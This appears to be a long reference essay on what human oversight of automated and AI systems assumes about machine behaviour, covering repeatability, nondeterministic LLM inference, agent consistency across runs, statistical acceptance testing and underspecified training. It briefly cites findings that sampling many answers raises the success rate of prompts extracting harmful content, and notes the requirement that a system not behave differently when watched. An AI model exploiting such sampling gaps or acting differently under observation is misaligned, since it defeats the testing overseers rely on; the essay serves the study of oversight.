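# What human oversight assumes about machine behaviour, and whether learned and adaptive systems meet those assumptions

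## What human oversight assumes about the machine

Human oversight is the assigned activity of monitoring an automated system and intervening to reduce the risk of its use. Examples include a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan and corrects the report, an operator in the control room of a chemical plant, and a tutor who reads a chatbot's conversations with students at the end of the week. The person who monitors and may intervene is the overseer, whether or not that person also uses the system. Lawmakers rely on overseers a good deal. For instance, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

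Much of the research on why oversight fails concerns the person, who may get bored, defer to the machine or lack the authority to contradict it. But a person can watch and correct a machine only if it behaves in certain ways, and those who set up oversight often take that behaviour for granted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight in practice rests on flawed assumptions. Some concern the operator, or how the operator and system affect each other. Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will pass unusual cases to a person.

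### Gates, switches and layers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give one of the fullest recent definitions of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Dagstuhl in Germany. They treat oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to someone, train that person and make room for the work. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening ranges from correcting one output to retraining the system. They judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so an overseer who reads every output but misses the harmful ones has not overseen effectively.

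A person is in the loop when nothing takes effect without their decision, and on the loop when the system acts by default and they can correct it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A widely used scale of automation levels places the two positions one level apart. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see this as a difference in kind, because if the human falls asleep, the process stops at level 5 but continues at level 6.

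Baum and Laux also hold that oversight happens only on the loop, because someone whose approval the process requires is part of that process and can approve every request without overseeing anything. In practice, though, AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools and acting on other systems, commonly ask their users for permission as they go. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer, and Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles. It seems best to treat approval as a position in the process and oversight as a job, which the person in that position may or may not be doing.

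The timing of oversight varies too. A driver who watches a self-driving car and can grab the wheel oversees it in real time. Emergency braking is over before a person can react, but someone can set the braking thresholds in advance and revise them after reviewing how the car behaved. Baum and Laux count this as anticipatory oversight. Oversight can also come afterwards. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The comments could only affect the assistant's later behaviour, and the team used them to update the model just once. The tutors remained unsure throughout whether their interventions mattered.

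Large organisations spread oversight over layers. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, the real-time layer is the radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. The systemic layer is the developer who watches results across many patients for drift, a gradual worsening of the tool's performance, and retrains the tool. The compliance layer is the compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. Any of them can pass a problem to another layer, which helps when the radiologist sees a pattern she cannot fix.

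### The machine the early designers had in view

Engineers worked out much of this arrangement, which they called supervisory control, before machine learning came into wide use. Its best-known theorist was the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan. One early study, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), dealt with people who steer semi-autonomous underwater vehicles from a distance. In February 1983, nine specialists met in Florida to review work on the idea. Their report, Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), describes an operator who sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer itself controls the process through sensors and actuators. The operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, learns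 from what happened and then repeats the cycle. This description fitted the operation of aircraft, ships, power stations and chemical plants, as well as simpler cases such as a lift attendant pressing "door open" for a late passenger.

The machine in these writings controls a physical process, using target values that an engineer chose for variables such as temperature, pressure or altitude. A fault appears as a difference between the plant's actual state and its permitted state. The workshop's participants thought that analysts could describe even unfamiliar emergencies, which nobody could plan for in detail, as a set of such differences. They called the ability to predict the consequences of an action, whether the operator's or the controller's, "fundamental to the notion of control". They also said that an operator's trust had two dimensions, whether the consequences were predictable and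 whether they were desirable, and remarked that people would want to foresee trouble even when they could not avoid it.

People worried about human oversight even of that machine. The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is about process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's skills fade without practice, and attention fades faster. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) summarises her idea of irony as a solution that enlarges the problem.

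Two of Bainbridge's less quoted points are about the machine. The first is that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more dimensions into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor standard. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. The second point is that a good automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for the disturbance, so that no trend shows on the display until the process is beyond control.

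### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The overseer needs causal power, which means being able to take an action that averts the risk. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to tell that a risk is imminent and which action would help. The other two conditions are self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

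Whether an overseer has fitting intentions depends on the person and the employer. Self-control also depends mostly on them, but the machine can affect it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders. Causal power and epistemic access depend directly on how the machine behaves. A stop button gives the overseer no causal power if the machine doesn't respond to it, and Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. Training can't help the overseer know the system's state if that state leaves no trace a person can read.

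Oversight requires the machine to behave well, but that is far from sufficient, because an organisation can itself deprive overseers of causal power. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A better-behaved algorithm would not have given the group that power.

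### Seven assumptions

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes and then watches the effect. One of their cases is a tool that looks for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reviews the flags and can override them. For this oversight to work, the tool has to meet seven requirements, which arise in the tests done before she first sees it and in the steps of the loop.

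1. It repeats itself. Test results tell the radiologist something about Tuesday's patient only if the tool treats the same scan the same way on Tuesday. Repeatability also helps once she reports a fault, since a developer who can't reproduce the fault will struggle to find its cause.

2. It follows a complete and fixed specification, a statement made before testing of what counts as correct behaviour. Monitoring compares what happened with what should have happened. Without the second half of the comparison the radiologist has only her own opinion of the scan, which may be excellent, but then she is doing the diagnosis again and not checking the tool.

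3. It works under known conditions and hands over to a person when it leaves them. The makers tested the tool on certain scanners and certain patients. Handover, the transfer of a decision or of control to a person, is the least demanding of the ways in which Gaube and colleagues think oversight can be effective, and even that requires something to trigger the transfer. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and carry on regardless, because nobody built a mechanism for it to defer.

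4. It errs in ways that a person can foresee and recognise. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection: the overseer picks signs of trouble out of a stream of normal output. The signs have to exist, she has to notice them, and she has to read them correctly. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason.

5. It stays the system that somebody approved. The hospital's approval, the radiologist's training and her feeling for where the tool is weak all describe the past. Sheridan and Hennessy expected operators' trust to become better judged over time, given reasonable feedback. That works if the experience is about one and the same system.

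6. It is independent of its overseer, in both directions. The tool must not behave differently because someone is watching, and her judgement must not come from the tool. Baum and Laux describe a clinician in intensive care who has worked so long with an early-warning system that she now sees danger the way the system represents it, even when she overrules it. They call the arrangement precarious, since an overseer has to be able to assess the system at least partly on her own.

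7. It leaves time for an intervention, and the intervention works. Bainbridge was strict about this. For failures that run their course within seconds she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the damage would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

### Counting the errors left

A little arithmetic shows how these assumptions bear on the result. The formula is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a published model:

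errors left = N × e × (1 − d × t × s)

N is the number of cases and e is the system's error rate. The overseer notices a share d of the errors, and a share t of those in time to intervene. A share s of these interventions works.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% wrong, which makes 200 errors. If the overseer notices 80% of them (d = 0.8), and t and s are both 0.95, about 56 errors remain. If the errors become harder to recognise and the overseer notices only 40%, while t and s stay the same, about 128 remain. The oversight still removes 72 errors, but it leaves more than twice as many as someone who planned for 56 would expect. Halving t or s instead would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies d, t and s.

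Specifications, recognisable errors and independence mainly affect d. Speed and working controls affect t and s. Last month's figures can be used only if the assumptions of repeatability, known conditions and stability hold. If the system or its surroundings have changed, the 2% and the 80% no longer describe the current situation.

The formula also treats e and d as independent, and Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt that. Operators stop watching closely when a machine has run well for a long time. Suppose an improved system errs in 1% of cases, but the overseer now notices only 40% of the errors instead of 80%. About 64 errors remain, more than the 56 that remained with the worse system and the attentive overseer.

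The formula's biggest omission is wrong overrides. Sterz and colleagues point to evidence that people sometimes trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and overrule correct outputs. In the first example, the system gets 9,800 cases right. If the overseer wrongly overrides 1% of those, she adds 98 errors to the 56 that remain. At about 1.5%, she adds as many errors as she removes. The formula also counts every error as equally harmful and doesn't account for clusters of errors that overwhelm the overseer. It fits case-by-case oversight, whereas developers in the systemic layer mostly work on e for the next round.

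### Learned systems, adaptive systems and the claim under test

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, and its parameters stay fixed in use. An adaptive system changes its behaviour in use, through continued training, stored memory, accumulated context or updates. Aviation rules draw a similar line between learned and learning systems. The CT tool with frozen parameters is learned. A chatbot that keeps notes on conversations and uses them in later ones is adaptive, even if its parameters never change. For the overseer, a product that its vendor updates every few weeks is also adaptive.

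Learned systems are often confused with adaptive ones. Freezing the parameters of a learned system removes one source of change, but it doesn't produce a specification. Nobody wrote the rule by which the CT tool distinguishes a bleed from a shadow, and that is still true after the tool is frozen. Adaptation is also older than machine learning. *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) clarifies terms that engineers had by then used for up to 50 years, including adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings as the process changes.

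Critics of oversight often make an argument of the same form about each of the seven assumptions. They say that oversight needs a certain property, that learned or adaptive systems lack it, and that oversight of these systems therefore fails unless someone redesigns the system or the oversight.

Each step can go wrong. Oversight may need less than the full property: a radiologist may not need to know which scans the tool will misread if she knows roughly how often it misreads them. Lacking P is usually a matter of degree, and a frozen classifier may have a property that an agent with a memory lacks. Failure is also a matter of degree, as the difference between 56 and 128 remaining errors illustrates. And people draw different conclusions from the same missing property. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an AI agent's action sequences and failures beforehand, because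 its makers built it to be flexible. They still see a use for oversight. They conclude that testing before release cannot be enough, so people have to judge the agent's actions while it runs, and that developers should design agents with the overseer's attention and understanding in mind.

The standing objection to this argument is that conventional automation often lacked P too. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise a talk in which the researchers Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg reviewed the older literature on imperfect automation and concluded that many of the "new" problems are "not so new at all". The early texts support this conclusion. Bainbridge described controllers that masked their own failures, and she named designers' errors as a major source of operating trouble. Sheridan and Hennessy admitted that engineers could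 not quantify the criteria for good control, especially outside routine operation, so the specification was incomplete. A recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software, which adjusted the stabiliser automatically and involved no machine learning, sometimes pushed the nose down when pilots did not expect it. According to the EDPS, crews had too little information and training and struggled to override it. Two fatal crashes followed in 2018 and 2019.

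The force of the objection depends on whether oversight worked in those older cases. If conventional systems lacked P and people still oversaw them well enough, then oversight never needed P and the argument's first premise is false. If they lacked P and oversight failed, the argument still stands, but the problem is old and some of the remedies may be too. The answer may differ among the seven properties. For example, a plant controller of 1983 could run unchanged for years, so its operators knew exactly which system they were watching, but a fault in it could still be invisible to them until it was too late to act.

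## Determinism and repeatable outputs

If the CT tool misses a bleed on Tuesday but flags it when the developer reruns the scan on Wednesday, nobody can rule out that the radiologist misread her screen. Determinism means that the same complete input and state always give the same output. If the tool were deterministic, rerunning it with Tuesday's input and state would show whether it had flagged the bleed.

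Oversight relies on repeatable outputs to test changes as well as to replay incidents. After each change to a system, developers run regression tests, which put a stored set of cases through the new version and compare its outputs with the old ones. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that tests of an agent's outputs become unreliable if the agent behaves differently from run to run. Repairs also become harder to check. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single clean run after a repair is weak evidence that it worked, because a useless repair would produce a clean run 90% of the time. The chance that a useless repair would produce only clean runs falls below 5% after 29 runs.

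People who contest a decision also need repeatability. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application and the applicant says it used the wrong income. A reviewer can correct the figure and rerun the application, but if the answer might have changed anyway, comparing the two results won't show whether the error affected the decision. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025) add that many countries treat it as deception or discrimination when a company's chatbot answers identical questions differently.

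### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure picks one. This procedure usually samples, meaning it picks at random but favours more probable tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. Developers use sampling because it makes the text less repetitive and can raise accuracy on maths problems, since the system can work through a problem several times and take the most common answer. At temperature zero the procedure always picks the most probable token, so in theory the output doesn't vary.

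A computation can also vary from run to run without any randomness in its design. If a hundred processor cores each add a number to a shared total as soon as they finish, the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first. In computer arithmetic, that order can change the total.

Sometimes the computation is perfectly repeatable, but the output depends on something the user didn't supply and can't see. The provider may have replaced the model behind an unchanged name, or the server may be busier than it was a minute ago. Whether such a system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input.

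### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Language models give varying answers even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the most thorough explanation, which begins with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of significant digits. If a machine keeps three digits, it adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

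The order of addition depends on the batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, as a batch, because graphics processors (GPUs) work most efficiently that way. With a large batch, each core can handle one request and do all of its additions in a fixed order. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the result. The engineers found this behaviour in three operations that a language model performs repeatedly: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones.

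Batch size depends in turn on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which no user can see or control.

The difference is usually far too small to matter, except when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny shift puts "butter" ahead. The model then writes the rest of the recipe around butter, and the two texts diverge.

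Many engineers had blamed the race between processor cores for outputs that vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong, because a language model's forward pass, the computation that produces each token, typically contains no such race. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result every time. The whole server also returns the same answers when given the same full set of requests. One user's answer can still vary, because it also depends on other users' requests.

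To see how much this matters, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the three operations with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

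Deterministic software runs more slowly. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software. The company said it had not put much effort into optimising the kernels. Joshi and colleagues report that later systems reduced the slowdown but did not eliminate it.

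### How much the answers differ

The Feynman test used one prompt, and both birthplaces are correct. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, tested more prompts but used older, smaller models. She ran each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature zero and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. GPT-4o mini, which she accessed over the internet, scored 0.24, and Llama 3.1 8B, which she ran locally, scored 0.09. A model that never varied would still score between 0.03 and 0.05, since its one answer counts as distinct. The local model therefore gave two or three versions of each answer, and GPT-4o mini gave five to seven. These figures are rough because they count a harmless paraphrase the same as a reversed recommendation. Nicholson ran the local model with a batch size of one, so other users' traffic can't explain its variation.

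Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined token probabilities rather than the output text. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times per prompt at each of several batch sizes, on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size. The model and the hardware made little difference.

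Their explanation lies in the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of one of them is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is its lead in raw score over the other. Rounding disturbs d by about the same amount everywhere, but the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If d grows by 0.1, a probability of 0.500 rises to 0.525, whereas 0.990 rises only to 0.991. Fu and colleagues suggest that a developer could therefore estimate from a single run how exposed an answer is, by checking how many of its tokens were close contests. They tested only single-GPU setups and one number format, and large commercial models run on many GPUs at once. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who contests a decision. If the verdict hangs on one token, a rerun is most likely to change it when the model was almost evenly split.

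Deliberate sampling produces far more variation than rounding does. Pinhanez and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to a model ten times and called the model consistent on that question if at least nine answers agreed. At a temperature of 0.3, the small models were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions. Llama 3 8B's consistency fell from 53% to 11% as the temperature rose to 1.0. Its accuracy over the whole test differed by only about half a percentage point between repetitions, so monitoring average accuracy would not have revealed the inconsistency. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99% of questions at the low temperature. One of them, Mixtral, was consistent on 99% of questions but consistently wrong on 29%.

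### Agents on repeated runs

An agent has many more opportunities to diverge, because a different word early on can lead to a different search, which returns different documents and prompts a different next step. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* cites an earlier finding that agents answering research-style questions followed between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions in ten runs, and that inconsistency predicted failure.

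Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from that of its trajectories, the paths it takes to reach them. An agent that succeeds every time by a different route is consistent only in outcome. They note that this variation makes compliance auditing harder and changes how the agent can fail. They score outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, so the score measures consistency separately from ability. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability, which in their index also includes robustness to disturbances and how well a model's confidence matches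 its results.

Newer models can still produce different results when a task is repeated. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on each of 50 tasks from a benchmark of professional work, under identical settings. The share of tasks whose result changed between pass, partial credit and fail ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. When the team ran the benchmark's grading scripts, which are conventional software, five times on the same output, the verdict stayed the same for all 108 of the benchmark's tasks.

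The team then applied the check to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, using public leaderboard runs of newer agents. Of 180 tasks that an agent passed in its first recorded run, 68 failed in at least one of the five runs. On both benchmarks, the recorded passes tended to be better than the repeats, as one would expect if luck had contributed to them. An organisation that approves an agent after one successful demonstration will probably have seen it perform better than it usually does.

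These percentages also vary between batches of runs. Sonnet's 46% comes from a batch on 50 of the 87 tasks, while a separate batch on all 87 gave 25%. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures and say that more than five runs would make the estimate more precise. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on the professional tasks, so it is unclear whether newer models are becoming more consistent.

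Two smaller studies show how easily a summary score misleads. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times through 32 scenarios, using GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen in the expectation that the variation would show. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet the agent passed just 15 scenarios every time. It failed one every time and passed the other 16 on some runs but not others. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents reconstruct circuits from experiments on their pins, two runs of GPT-6 Astra differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points per task, and two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 by 16.0. Two other models looked steadier, but only because they scored near zero both times.

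### Learning is not what breaks repeatability

None of this variation comes from training. Once developers freeze a network's parameters, running it is ordinary arithmetic, and batch-invariant kernels make that arithmetic repeatable. Engineers in regulated industries take this for granted. For example, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a slide deck by the Federal Aviation Administration's chief AI scientist (Pham, 2024), describes learned AI as producing deterministic algorithms. Even an adaptive system can be deterministic if its memory and accumulated context count as part of its state. Replaying an incident then requires the system's state at that moment, which the system may since have overwritten.

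Conventional software has met the assumption of repeatable outputs only where engineers required it. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically. Scientists who run large simulations have never had that guarantee. Joshi and colleagues recount that simulation results can change with the scheduling of processes and the number of cores, and that remedies such as recording a run to replay it exactly take extra time and memory.

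Determinism lets an investigator reproduce an answer after the event, but it does not ensure that an overseer can predict the answer beforehand. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software followed fixed rules and still surprised its pilots. A deterministic language model gives the same answer to the same prompt, but people word the same request in different ways. When Nicholson reworded her prompts slightly, keeping the meaning, the share of distinct answers at temperature zero rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama. Batch-invariant kernels would not remove the variation caused by rewording.

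### The argument against forcing determinism

*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and claims that determinism can make a system look safer than it is. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a test at temperature zero looks at only one of them for each prompt. Suppose a fraction q of the answers the model might give to some prompt is harmful, and the single most probable answer is harmless. The test records no risk. But if the product samples, and a user presses "regenerate" until k answers have appeared, the chance that at least one is harmful is

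1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 1% and k at 16, that comes to about 15%. Joshi and colleagues also give success rates for prompts that try to extract harmful content from seven models. For one of them, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the rate is 3% at temperature zero and 28% when the attacker gets eight samples. The researchers describe these figures as simulations, so it is safer to read them as illustrations than as measurements. The attacker also gets eight attempts in one case and one in the other, which would widen the gap for any model with some chance of misbehaving.

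The formula is still right, and it is hard to dispute the practical lesson that a test at temperature zero is a poor guide to a product that samples. The argument is weaker if the product also runs at temperature zero, since the tested prompt will then never produce the rarer answers. It still has some force, because users will phrase their requests in ways the testers didn't try.

Testers can sample many answers even when the computation is deterministic. Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic computation because testing requires many samples, but the two conflict only because they define exact determinism to exclude sampling. Software can sample with pseudorandom numbers, which are completely determined by a starting value called the seed. With batch-invariant kernels and recorded seeds, a tester can draw 1,000 different answers and reproduce any one of them later. That is better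 for oversight than a single fixed answer or 1,000 answers that nobody can recover. Joshi and colleagues accept exact determinism for debugging and regression tests. They worry that it makes a successful attack repeatable, which is true, but it also lets the developer reproduce the attack and check that a repair has stopped it.

They also distinguish two weaker goals that suit other parts of oversight. Distributional reproducibility means the proportions of different outcomes stay the same, even if individual outputs differ. An organisation needs this when it uses last month's error rate to plan this month's staffing. Semantic stability means the substance of an answer stays the same even if its wording changes, which is almost all that an applicant contesting a loan decision needs.

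### Logs, fixed versions and statistical acceptance

The easiest remedy is a complete log. To replay a language model's answer, an investigator needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions and retrieved documents, together with the sampling settings, the seed and the exact model version. For an agent, the log must also include its memory and every response from its tools, which the investigator can feed back to it during the replay, because a website or database may have changed since. Even when an exact replay is impossible, the log still shows what the system did. The investigator needs a rerun only to find out why the system did it, or what would have happened if some fact had been different.

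The organisation also has to keep the model, software libraries and type of GPU fixed, since Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different GPU or library version may change the result. Customers who reach a model over the internet depend on the provider for this. OpenAI has let them set a seed and has returned a "fingerprint" that helps them notice changes in its systems, but it has promised only mostly consistent results. Organisations that run the model themselves, or persuade their provider to offer batch-invariant inference, can use that method to remove the remaining variation. It is slower, so it probably makes more sense for loan decisions than for casual chat.

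If a system's outputs will keep varying, approval has to rest on statistics. The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. A 1% rate would still produce about 100 failures in 10,000 cases. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

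Much depends on whether the runs are independent. Three hundred runs of one prompt don't show how the system handles other prompts. If the system is deterministic, they amount to a single run, so the tester has to vary the inputs instead. Thirty runs on each of ten tasks fall somewhere between repeating one prompt and running three hundred independent tests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) accounts for this by separating the variation between runs of one task from the differences between tasks, and both from the uncertainty due to limited testing.

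Users often need a system to succeed repeatedly. If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs of a task, and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95^8, or about 66%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses the same calculation but notes that real runs are often not independent. The calculation can also be badly wrong when applied to an average over different tasks. Sonnet passed 19.3% of its individual runs on the 87 professional tasks. If every task had that same chance of success, Sonnet would pass about 0.03% of them five times in a row (0.193^5). It actually passed 13.8%, because it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. An overseer who knows which tasks it does reliably can spend her time on the rest.

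Regression tests can work in the same way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs each task several times and sorts tasks into those the agent always, sometimes or never solves. To judge a change, it applies McNemar's test, which compares how many tasks entered the "always" group with how many left it. If ten tasks leave the group after an update and two enter it, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

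## Specifications that are complete and fixed

If the CT tool marks the same shadow as a bleed on every run, the developer can reproduce the output, but she needs a standard to judge whether it is wrong. Engineers get that standard from a specification, which ideally stays fixed once testing begins.

### How requirements become code

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein, and the hospital needs one that never lets air into the line. Engineers turn that need into a requirement for the pump, for instance that the motor stops within half a second when a bubble passes the sensor. From this they derive requirements for the sensor, the motor and the software, and programmers write code to meet the software requirements. Engineers call this the flow-down of requirements. They also keep traces, which are records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that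 check it. If no code implements a requirement, a function is missing, and programmers must justify or remove any code that isn't linked to a requirement. If a nurse sees a bubble go by while the motor keeps turning, she knows the pump is at fault, and an investigator can follow the traces to the part that failed.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) distinguishes verification, which compares the system's behaviour with the specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification captures what people wanted. The pump would pass verification if it always stopped within half a second, but it would fail validation if half a second turned out to be too long.

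Training removes most of the steps between the need and the code. To build the CT tool, developers collect scans that radiologists have labelled "bleed" or "no bleed". They choose a loss function, which measures how far the tool's answers are from the labels, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, usually millions of them, until the loss is low. There may still be a top-level requirement, such as that the tool must find 95% of bleeds, but nobody can trace it to particular parameters. Kroll and Berzins call such a specification inductively defined, because the dataset and the training objective stand in for the rules. They ask what anyone could verify the system against.

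Aviation regulators have the same difficulty. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional techniques "assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and such explanations don't readily extend to AI. Its European counterpart, EASA (2026), told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that it may be hard to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking high-level requirements down into more detailed ones. The FAA notes that the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance have already replaced scenario-based algorithms with risk models developed through machine learning.

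The remaining requirement, that the tool detect 95% of bleeds, helps some overseers more than others. A developer who reviews 10,000 scans can check whether the tool meets it, but a radiologist reading one scan can't use an average to determine whether the tool has missed a bleed in that scan.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Developers can also be unable to tell from a test score which system they have built. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The procedure then provides no basis for choosing among them.

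Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and remains infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate

r = β − 1/D

Suppose officials in a city of one million start with ten cases and see infections grow by about 10% a day, so that r = 0.1. The values β = 0.2 and D = 10 fit this growth, and so do β = 0.6 and D = 2. For the first month the two models produce almost the same curve. Later they diverge. The share of the population infected at the peak is

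1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = βD

With the first pair of values, R is 2 and about 153,000 people are ill at the peak. With the second, R is 1.2 and the peak is about 15,000. The officials can't determine from the first month's data which peak to prepare for. If a program fits the model to those data, the pair it returns will depend on its starting values.

Neural networks have far more parameters that training can leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did not predict its score on pixelated ones. The standard deviation was much smaller for some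 other changes, such as extra brightness (0.3 points), so underspecification matters more for some properties than for others. The team also trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

In a better-known kind of failure, the training data favour a bad rule. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous, and a classifier trained on photographs of the lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. One would expect every copy trained on those data to learn the same rule. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, the data fit a good rule and several bad ones, and chance determines which one the model learns. This makes the overseer's experience with a tool less useful, because retraining it on the same data with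 a new seed may change its weak spots without changing its test score.

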